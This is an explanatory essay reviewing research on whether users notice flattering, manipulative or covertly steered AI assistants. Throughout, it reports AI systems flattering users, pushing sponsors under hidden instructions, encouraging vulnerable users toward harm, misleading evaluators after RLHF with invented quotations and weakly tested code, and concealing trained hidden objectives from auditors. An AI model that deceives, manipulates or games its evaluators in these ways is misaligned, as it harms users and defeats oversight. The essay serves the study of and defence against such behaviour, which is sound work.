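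Crude wording probably makes flattery easier to notice too, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the comments analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, people often mentioned superlative praise or closing remarks that seemed designed to please. Some had tested ChatGPT on things they could judge for themselves, such as the quality of their own writing. Others had compared its answers with books, search results or other chatbots. These comments show how people catch flattery, but not how many people miss it. OpenAI also withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 after a public backlash, which suggests that people notice flattery when it is strong enough.

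In ordinary use, people often don't notice when an assistant pushes a view or flatters them. In an experiment described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots for problem-solving, one more sycophantic than the other. Half noticed no difference. Participants sometimes attributed differences to the task or to how they had phrased their questions. A few became suspicious of the flattering tone and took it as a hint that the answers might be wrong. Similarly, people reported bias more often when assistants openly praised sponsored books than when the assistants had been told to hide the promotion.

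Flattery can also influence people when it is neutrally worded. Cheng and colleagues wrote some answers in a warm, chatty style and others in a neutral one, and the style made no significant difference to how much flattery changed people's judgement of the dispute. A user who learns to distrust gushing praise will therefore still be exposed to flattery in neutral language.

News readers relied heavily on the outlet's name, and assistants give users far fewer cues. Many readers know which way Fox News leans, but an assistant that agrees with everyone has no fixed lean to learn. Knowing that an answer came from an AI didn't protect users from flattery either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an answer came from an AI and others that the same answer came from a person. Participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

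## Do labels, warnings and comparisons help?

Warnings can make people less likely to follow an assistant's steering, sometimes without making them more likely to report it. In the book experiment, by contrast, labels led more people to report bias, but almost as many chose a sponsored book as without labels. Researchers therefore have to measure noticing and resisting separately. Users mainly need to resist steering, but a developer who relies on their reports needs them to notice it.

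### What disclosure does to audiences and advisers

On average, disclosing sponsorship lowers people's opinions of the brand and the source, and makes the content less credible to them. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) found this by combining 61 papers based on 57 data sets.

Averages like these may reflect a strong reaction from a few people. If one reader in ten notices a label and thinks one point less of the brand, the average falls by only a tenth of a point. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, concluded that few people are aware of disclosures, but that those who are use what they know about persuasion tactics. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether disclosure makes people read more critically or makes them less willing to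 buy.

A label may work better if people already know how to interpret it. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) describes an experiment in which labels created more distrust of brand content among people who had first read a message about persuasion, and among those with more media literacy.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined two reasons for this. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

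In an invented example, an adviser overstates the value of a jar of coins by $4 and a client takes $1 off the adviser's figure, so the client's estimate is $3 too high. After disclosing a conflict of interest, the adviser overstates the value by $8 and the client takes $3 off. The client is now more sceptical, but the estimate is $5 too high.

Competition may make advisers more careful. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients about the values of coin jars and had an incentive to overstate the value of one jar. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

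A company that expects users to give less weight to labelled recommendations could tell its AI assistant to make those recommendations more forcefully.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic, because disclosure works best when participants can clearly see that the adviser is lying on purpose. But an adviser can be biased and still sincere, and a sycophantic assistant may flatter users without being told to.

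### Can people learn to spot manipulation?

Psychological inoculation exposes people to weak examples of manipulative tactics so that they recognise the tactics later. In the game Bad News, for example, players play someone who produces misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) reports that playing the game made people rate tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable.

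That result alone could mean that players had become suspicious of everything. The best evidence against this is a 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, it found that inoculation helps people tell reliable content from unreliable content without creating general distrust. In signal detection terms, people became more sensitive and didn't just lower their threshold for calling something unreliable.

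Recognising a tactic doesn't always lead to better judgement. In five studies with 7,286 participants, inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they also got a reminder to think about accuracy.

Most of this research used tweets, headlines and similar material. A conversation with an assistant is harder to judge, because manipulative messages can be mixed in with helpful ones and users have to make decisions during the conversation.

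### The barking dog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested training and live warnings in such conversations. They asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation about social media, both with GPT-4o's help. The two conversations had 28 turns, and at ten of them the assistant had hidden instructions to manipulate the user. It might flatter them, claim human memories or slip in a topic they hadn't asked about. At one point it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel nearby in one plain sentence.

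After each manipulative message, participants decided whether to follow the assistant's suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. Participants were in five groups of 30. Two groups were briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. Two others had an animated dog beside the chat, which barked and displayed a warning when a separate AI model detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

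| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged no manipulative messages. The differences in flagging between groups were not statistically significant, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

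The warning that people could dismiss reduced how often they followed the assistant by 18 percentage points. Based on the published standard deviations, the true effect could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. It was the only measure with a significant effect, but that doesn't show that it works better than the briefings. The two briefing groups together followed the assistant about 12 points less often than the group with no help, and the gap between the briefings and the warning could easily be due to chance.

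The flags are weak evidence that people resisted without noticing, because a participant who has just been warned about a message has little reason to flag it as well. But the warnings don't seem to have left participants with a stronger impression of being manipulated. When participants rated how much manipulation there had been, those with the dismissable warning averaged 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 in the group with no help.

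Following fewer suggestions isn't always an improvement. On the flattery turns, the assistant complimented the user and then made a suggestion that might have been good. The hotel choice is a better test because one hotel was clearly worse. Half of the people with no help (15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those with the dismissable warning.

Participants who flagged more messages did not resist more suggestions. Those who were better at telling real headlines from false ones flagged slightly more messages but followed just as many suggestions. Those who trusted AI more followed more suggestions, although the researchers measured trust only after the conversations. Participants flagged claims of human experience most often (14% of the time) but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

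### Labelling the manipulation itself

A larger experiment found that detailed warnings can remove most of a manipulative assistant's influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in the PUPPET study. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM.

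After the assistant's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who clicked on a tagged reply saw the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of how they might work and what hidden aim they might serve. Users could also open a summary of the conversation, with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

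Smith and colleagues had learned from 12 interviews to keep most of this optional. An earlier version had a panel listing every tactic so far, which people found overwhelming and rarely used.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's aim with the ordinary window, and 3.3 points with DISARM, which is 78% less. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about four points.

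People also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the other group) and trusted the assistant's intentions much less. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the assistant's ethics.

Several features of the experiment probably improved DISARM's results. The assistant had instructions to back off when users resisted, so users who argued more because of the warnings faced gentler manipulation. Users who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may also not have wanted to admit that it changed their minds. And DISARM only had to display the tactic and aim that the assistant wrote down before each reply, not detect them.

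No company that manipulates its users would provide such notes. Smith and colleagues tried to build a detector that used only the text of the replies, but its judgements hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

The researchers also classified 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM. In 40%, the user just carried on the conversation. Users disputed the assistant's arguments in 28% and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. Users who argued more tended to change their beliefs less, but questioning the assistant's motives was not clearly related to how far beliefs moved towards its aim. People who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protected them.

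### A warning that weakened good advice

Both of those experiments warned people about an assistant that really was manipulating them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about an assistant that was trying to correct people's mistakes.

In one study, 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, each had a short conversation with ChatGPT. It was instructed to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful. Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read a general notice that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party. A fourth also read about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with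 a politician from the other party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general notice made no detectable difference. Agreement fell by 0.93 points with the warning about training data and by 0.86 with the version with Altman, which is 28% less than with no warning. About 34% of people who got no warning gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning.

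Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans read that it leaned left. The two warnings can't both have been accurate about the same model, yet neither worked significantly better than the other. Any politician who wants voters to ignore an assistant could give them the same kind of warning, whether or not it was accurate.

The transcripts suggest that the strongest warning made people more inclined to argue. They wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT said, but didn't become more dismissive. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and their trust in chatbots in general fell slightly.

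### Why did some warnings work?

The table compares these warnings with the ones from earlier experiments on books, writing assistants and search rankings.

| Warning | When people saw it | What it told them | Reduced influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and labels in the bookshop | Before and during | Which books were sponsored | Not detectably |
| Warnings about autocomplete | Before or after | That the assistant was biased | Not detectably |
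| General notice about ChatGPT | Before | That AI can be biased | Not detectably |
| Party warning about ChatGPT | Before | Which way it leaned | Yes |
| Banner above search results | During | Which candidate they favoured | Yes |
| Dismissable warning from the dog | During | What kind of manipulation to suspect | Yes |
| DISARM | During | Which words were manipulative, and why | Yes |

Timing probably matters, since three of the four successful warnings appeared while people were being influenced. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the party warning worked even though it came before the conversation, and the bookshop labels didn't work even though they were visible during it.

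A warning's content seems at least as important. The successful warnings identified the direction of the bias or the tactic being used, so people knew what to correct for. The clearest evidence comes from the two kinds of notice about ChatGPT shown at the same point in the same experiment. The notice that said which way ChatGPT leaned worked significantly better than the one that said only that AI can be biased.

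The bookshop labels were specific too, but they marked the sponsored books, not the arguments for them. They also gave people little reason to think the assistant was working against them, since a sponsored book can still be a good one. The party warning and DISARM, by contrast, both presented the assistant as an opponent. This fits Cain and Banker's view that disclosure works best when the adviser's bad faith is obvious.

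The results may also conflict less than they appear to in the table. The bookshop labels could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 15 points, and the dog's warnings could have had an effect as small as eight points. No experiment has varied timing, detail and hostility separately, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess.

### Do warnings make people distrust good advice?

Some warnings clearly help, as the ChatGPT experiment shows. Whether a warning system does more good than harm depends largely on how often it is wrong.

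Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative assistant, so it can't show what the interface would do to honest advice. The dog's mistakes are more informative. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector caught about 8.7 of the ten manipulative messages and raised about 4.1 alarms on the other 18. That is a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 23%, or a d′ of about 1.9. This is much better than most people do in the experiments on slant and sponsorship. (These rates assume that the assistant followed its script, which it mostly did.)

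Even so, the detector would be of little use with a mostly honest assistant. If one message in 100 were manipulative, it would catch that message 87% of the time but also raise about 22 false alarms on the other 99, so only about one warning in 27 would be right. Users would presumably learn to ignore its warnings or start to doubt a lot of good advice. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether false alarms affected those choices.

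### Is manipulation easier to see in a comparison?

People recognise manipulation much more often when they can see an ordinary answer next to the manipulative one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 pairs of answers from an AI assistant. In each pair, one answer used a manipulative tactic and the other handled the same request without it. The researchers asked whether either answer felt manipulative.

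Participants recognised the manipulative answer in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%). This may be too high, because the paper also reports that they recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, or 68%. Both figures are far above the 22% of people who reported bias in the book experiment.

The comparison accounts for only part of the improvement. The participants were 18 to 29 years old and used AI often. Some of the examples were blatant, such as a chatbot that played a Disney princess and turned sexual with a 14-year-old. The interviewer also asked about manipulation every time and explained the tactic to anyone who had missed it, so participants soon knew what to look for. The paper doesn't report how often they called the ordinary answer manipulative, so d′ can't be calculated.

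Recognition varied a lot between tactics. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised promotion of particular brands, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery as manipulative, even with a plain answer beside it.

The advantage of a comparison is partly statistical. How suspicious an answer feels depends on the question as well as on any manipulation. An answer about mattresses will mention brands, and an answer to someone in distress will be warm. If two answers respond to the same question, those features are common to both and largely cancel out. Let *q* be the share of the variance in suspicion that comes from the question. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the chance of picking the manipulative answer from a matched pair is

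Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − *q*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. Take a user with a d′ of 0.5, about the same as for unlabelled persuasion in the book experiment. Judging one answer at a time, she would be right at most 60% of the time if half of the answers were manipulative. With two answers to unrelated questions (*q* = 0), she would pick the manipulative one 64% of the time. If three-quarters of the variance came from the question, a matched pair would raise this to 76%.

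A comparison also shows people what the assistant left out. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user had stopped taking medication and the assistant praised the decision. One participant found the praise heart-warming until she read the other answer, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider. She then wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

Ordinary users get only one answer, and asking the assistant to try again doesn't remove its hidden instructions or its training to please. They could ask another assistant the same question, but that takes time, and two assistants that both tend to flatter people may agree.

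Participants who recognised the manipulation still preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases (18%). Some enjoyed the flattery even though they knew it was flattery.

### Asking for a table

Users can sometimes avoid being steered, even when they don't notice the steering, by asking the assistant to set out the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* used flight-booking tests to compare four short requests that a user might add to a prompt.

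| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The table contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The most successful request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone achieved most of the reduction in sponsored recommendations. The table does seem to have helped with GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when the user asked only for the cheapest, and never when the user also asked for a table.

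The requests worked better than changing the company's own instructions. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to put the customer first reduced sponsored recommendations only from 45% to 26%.

This test involved only models, with no human participants. It was an easy case for a table because the prompt already contained both flights, so the model couldn't hide the cheaper one. A real assistant would often decide which flights to include and which details to compare.

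Some people may also be unable to use the trick. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for help, and the two OpenAI models promoted a sponsoring payday lender in all 200 trials. The researchers didn't test whether a table would have helped, but someone who needs money today may have no better loan to compare with the payday loan.

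## How far do the findings carry over to misaligned assistants?

The findings carry over best to behaviour whose results users can't check, such as flattery or a one-sided summary, and least well to failures that users run into directly, such as code that crashes.

The argument from advertising to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People often miss persuasion even when it carries a label.
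2. Misaligned behaviour carries no label.
3. So users will often miss misaligned behaviour.

### Does the argument work?

People often miss labelled persuasion, but how often depends on the format. Most readers failed to recognise sponsored articles, whereas Instagram users picked out two-thirds of commercial posts when researchers told them to look. Most of these misses also did people very little harm, so they don't show how closely someone would watch an assistant that manages their savings.

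The second premise is nearly always true. A company can label a recommendation that an airline paid for, but not a bias it hasn't discovered, and it won't label one it is hiding. The main exception is an assistant that admits to the behaviour when a user asks, which may happen. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours such as flattery, self-promotion or secret loyalty to a country. The models often confessed readily when asked, so the researchers had to train them not to, and after that they rarely confessed. Asking is therefore worth a try, but a denial is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

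Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a label is only one possible clue. Hardly anyone recognised the sponsored articles as advertising without the label, but it was almost the only clue. The articles were competently written and did readers no obvious harm. If an assistant deletes a user's files, the user can tell something is wrong without a label. The argument works only for misaligned behaviour that leaves no other sign a user would notice.

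Some differences between assistants and advertising make detection harder. Everyone who opens a newspaper's website can see the same sponsored article, so one reader who recognises it as advertising can warn the rest. An assistant writes each answer for one person, and it may treat people differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom used it as a therapy chatbot and said they felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Vulnerable users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice.

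The models therefore gave the bad advice only to users who approved of it, and the users most likely to object never saw it. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. But the researchers wrote background details that made each simulated user seem either gullible or independent. Real people would probably be harder for a model to tell apart.

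Other differences help users. A reader can't question a newspaper article, but a user can ask an assistant for its reasons, put the same question to a rival model, or describe a quarrel again from the other person's side. Users can also test much of what an assistant gives them, and can easily tell when a program it wrote doesn't run.

### When can users judge the result?

Economists sort these cases by when buyers can judge a good's quality, if they ever can. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) traces this approach to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 distinguished search goods, such as clothing, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn only through use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. A car may run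 perfectly after a repair, but its owner still can't tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that customers go on worrying about this after they have paid.

Misaligned behaviour can be sorted in the same way.

| When the user can judge the result | Type of good | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting on the answer | Search | A recommended flight that costs twice as much as the other one shown |
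| After acting on it | Experience | Code that crashes, a hotel booking that doesn't exist |
| Perhaps never | Credence | Flattery about a quarrel, a summary that leaves out inconvenient findings, code with a hidden security flaw |

Whether users can detect a problem in an assistant's output depends on what they know and what they are shown. An experienced programmer may spot a security flaw that a beginner would miss, and a traveller who sees only one flight can't tell that it is overpriced. Detection also takes effort. Anyone can check a summary by reading the whole document, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading it.

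An experiment in Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025) shows how much people's judgement can improve once they see the result. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using another AI model in place of customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next.

The researchers then gave 200 people shopping tasks with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

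| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Users' rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw how their decisions turned out, people rated the two assistants almost identically, though one served them far worse. Their initial ratings of the worse assistant had no detectable correlation with those outcomes. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on immediate ratings generated the false claim that two products had 8K resolution.

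Once people learned the result, the gap between the assistants was more than a point, so these users were quite good at detecting the problem by then, despite being very poor at it before. Real buyers would do somewhat worse, since nobody tells them whether their purchase met their needs. They might discover the problem weeks later, blame the shop and never mention it to the company that runs the assistant.

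Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They looked for cases where the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions, and for signs that it had done so.

Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon regretted it. Others had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them. Someone who sends a misjudged message usually finds out soon from the reply, but someone who wrongly thinks the police are watching him may never get such a clear answer. Some of the believers lost money or damaged relationships by acting on their beliefs, and even that seldom changed their minds.

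Each of these two patterns comes from an AI-written summary of only about 50 conversations. The researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many people who realised their mistake later.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to spot?

An assistant can also become harder to check without anyone intending it. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the training rewards those answers too.

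*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's errors more convincing. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the story. In another task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

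For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
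| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. With the specialised reward model, evaluators chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, whereas the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsense. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators thought of, even when it failed the full set. So broken code can be hard to spot, at least until someone uses it for its real purpose. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which suggests they hadn't become lazier.

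Later work has cast serious doubt on how the researchers trained these models. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll (ICLR Blogposts), examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could not identify correct answers. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward it only for sounding convincing.

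The critics reran the reading task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little but didn't get worse as its scores rose. The original result therefore seems fragile, and the missing text may not be its only cause.

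The critics reran only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say cutting text short is common in training. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

The critics are right that the experiment is poor evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but it is better evidence about people. Evaluators with a financial reason to be careful accepted far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. The reward model without access to the story was in much the same position as a user who asks about something she can't check. If developers train on her ratings, they reward answers that convince her, even when those answers are wrong.

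The critics accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened when companies trained models on users' ratings. (Carroll also co-led the experiment on vulnerable users.) In a separate experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

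### Can people find a hidden aim by chatting?

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study knew what counted as an error. Identifying an assistant's goal is harder, because each answer may look acceptable by itself.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and to conceal it when questioned, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The model tried to get high scores from a reward model by exploiting known biases in that reward model, according to United Nations University. For example, it named things in Python code in an unusual style. A user might find this odd, but would have little reason to see it as part of a hidden aim.

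VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data. All three found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not.

One team's failure is weak evidence, and the successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But the fourth team were researchers who knew there was something to find, a big advantage over ordinary users. In a follow-up with an open model, Anthropic also found that simple methods based only on the model's answers failed to reveal the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator later solved the original challenge, but it could analyse the training data and look inside the model as well as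 chat with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 models they had trained. An AI investigator questioned each model many times and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts.

The investigator's success depended heavily on the behaviour. It reliably identified flattery and self-promotion because they appeared in ordinary answers. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

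The most successful tool raised the overall rate to 58%. It used another AI to write a wide variety of prompts and had the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format, without looking inside the model. This suggests that access to the weights isn't always essential, and that a large part of the difficulty is thinking of the right things to ask. A single user asking about her own concerns will see only a small part of how an assistant behaves.

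The investigator found flattery easily, while people in the experiments on flattery mostly missed it. The investigator knew that the model had some concerning behaviour, compared many answers and had no stake in who was right in a quarrel. Users have none of these advantages unless they are already suspicious.

### How often would a user's report be right?

Suppose an assistant steers users in 1% of conversations, and users report 22% of those, the rate at which people noticed bias when an assistant pushed sponsored books. Suppose they also wrongly report 10% of the other conversations, close to the rate for the assistant that described every book neutrally.

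Of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve steering, and users report 22 of them. The other 9,900 produce 990 reports. The share of reports that are right is therefore

22 / (22 + 990) ≈ 2.2%.

A developer would have to check about 46 reports to find one case of steering, compared with about 100 conversations picked at random. The reports are therefore useful, but any single one is almost certainly a false alarm.

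The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All the rates are invented except the two in the first row.

| | Steered conversations reported | Other conversations reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Users notice all steering | 100% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Users raise fewer false alarms | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Failures are obvious | 80% | 1% | 45% |
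| Users like being steered | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than making users better at noticing steering. Even if users caught every case, more than nine in ten reports would still be wrong, because ordinary conversations are so much more common than steered ones.

Far fewer people would report bias without being asked about it. If correct and false reports both fell to a tenth of their original level, 2.2% of reports would still be correct, but the developer would find fewer cases.

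How common the steering is matters at least as much. If the assistant steered people in half of all conversations, 69% of reports would be right, so users' reports could be a good way to catch a company that promotes its sponsors all the time. Rare problems are much harder to catch this way. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If users reported those conversations at the same rates as in the original example, only about one report in 600 would be right.

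Users may not report such conversations any more often than others. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. As the last row of the table shows, when users like the behaviour, a developer will find it less often by following their reports than by picking conversations at random.

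## Can many users together catch what each one misses?

Many users together can catch a flaw that almost all of them miss, as long as a few find it obvious and can show it to others. Pooling users' feedback works much less well for subtle steering, because true reports are hard to find among the false ones. It can even mislead a developer if users like being steered.

### The case for large numbers

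User oversight can work even when most people miss a problem. One person who notices and complains may be enough, and popular assistants have many users.

Suppose each user independently has a probability *p* of noticing and reporting a flaw. The chance that one user doesn't report it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* users does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

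1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one user in 1,000 would report the flaw and 3,000 users encounter it, this gives

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If 99.9% of users miss a flaw and the rest report it, 3,000 users are very likely to produce at least one report. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. If all of them encountered a flaw that one user in a million would report, it should produce about 500 reports a week.

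### What breaks the calculation

The formula treats users as independent, but people often miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to every user, perhaps because they are omissions, and one user in 500 would report each of the others. The average chance that a user reports a flaw is still one in 1,000. But the chance that at least one of 3,000 users reports a given flaw falls from 95% to about 50%, and adding more users can't raise it above half.

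Some blind spots, such as political ones, differ between users. This helps users catch what others miss if an assistant has the same slant for everyone, but not if it agrees with each user's existing views.

The formula also applies only to people who encounter the flaw. If an assistant misbehaves with 2% of users, as in the experiment on vulnerable users, only 60 of the 3,000 see the problem. The chance of at least one report is then about 6%, or less if those 60 enjoy the behaviour.

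Finally, a report of bias doesn't establish that an assistant is biased. In the book experiment, 22% of people using the assistant that pushed sponsored books reported bias. At that rate, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten users reports it. But there is also a 68% chance that at least one of ten users of the neutral assistant reports bias. As the previous section's base-rate example showed, most reports are false if steering is rare.

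### Comparing report rates

A developer can give two versions of an assistant to two random groups of users and see which version gets more reports, without having to work out which reports are right.

Suppose again that one version steers users in 1% of conversations, that users report 22% of those, and that they wrongly report 10% of the rest. The overall report rate is

0.01 × 22% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.12%,

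compared with 10% for a version that never steers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.1012 × 0.8988) / 0.0012² ≈ 985,000

conversations. A person who had ten conversations a day would need 270 years to fill one group. If ChatGPT's 500 million users had just one conversation each per week, OpenAI could collect that many in about 20 minutes.

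The number of conversations needed depends heavily on how common the steering is. If it affected 10% of conversations instead of 1%, about 10,000 conversations per group would be enough. At 1%, if users reported both kinds of conversation only a tenth as often because nobody asked them, the developer would need about 11 million per group. Only a large company could manage that.

Even with many users, the comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, because it needs one version that doesn't steer. A small drop in false alarms can also hide the steering. If a friendlier tone cut the steering version's false alarm rate from 10% to 9.88%, the two versions would get the same number of reports.

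If users liked the steering and reported only 5% of the steered conversations, the steering version would get fewer reports than the honest one, and the developer would conclude that the steering version was better. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. With the update, the model flattered users more and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

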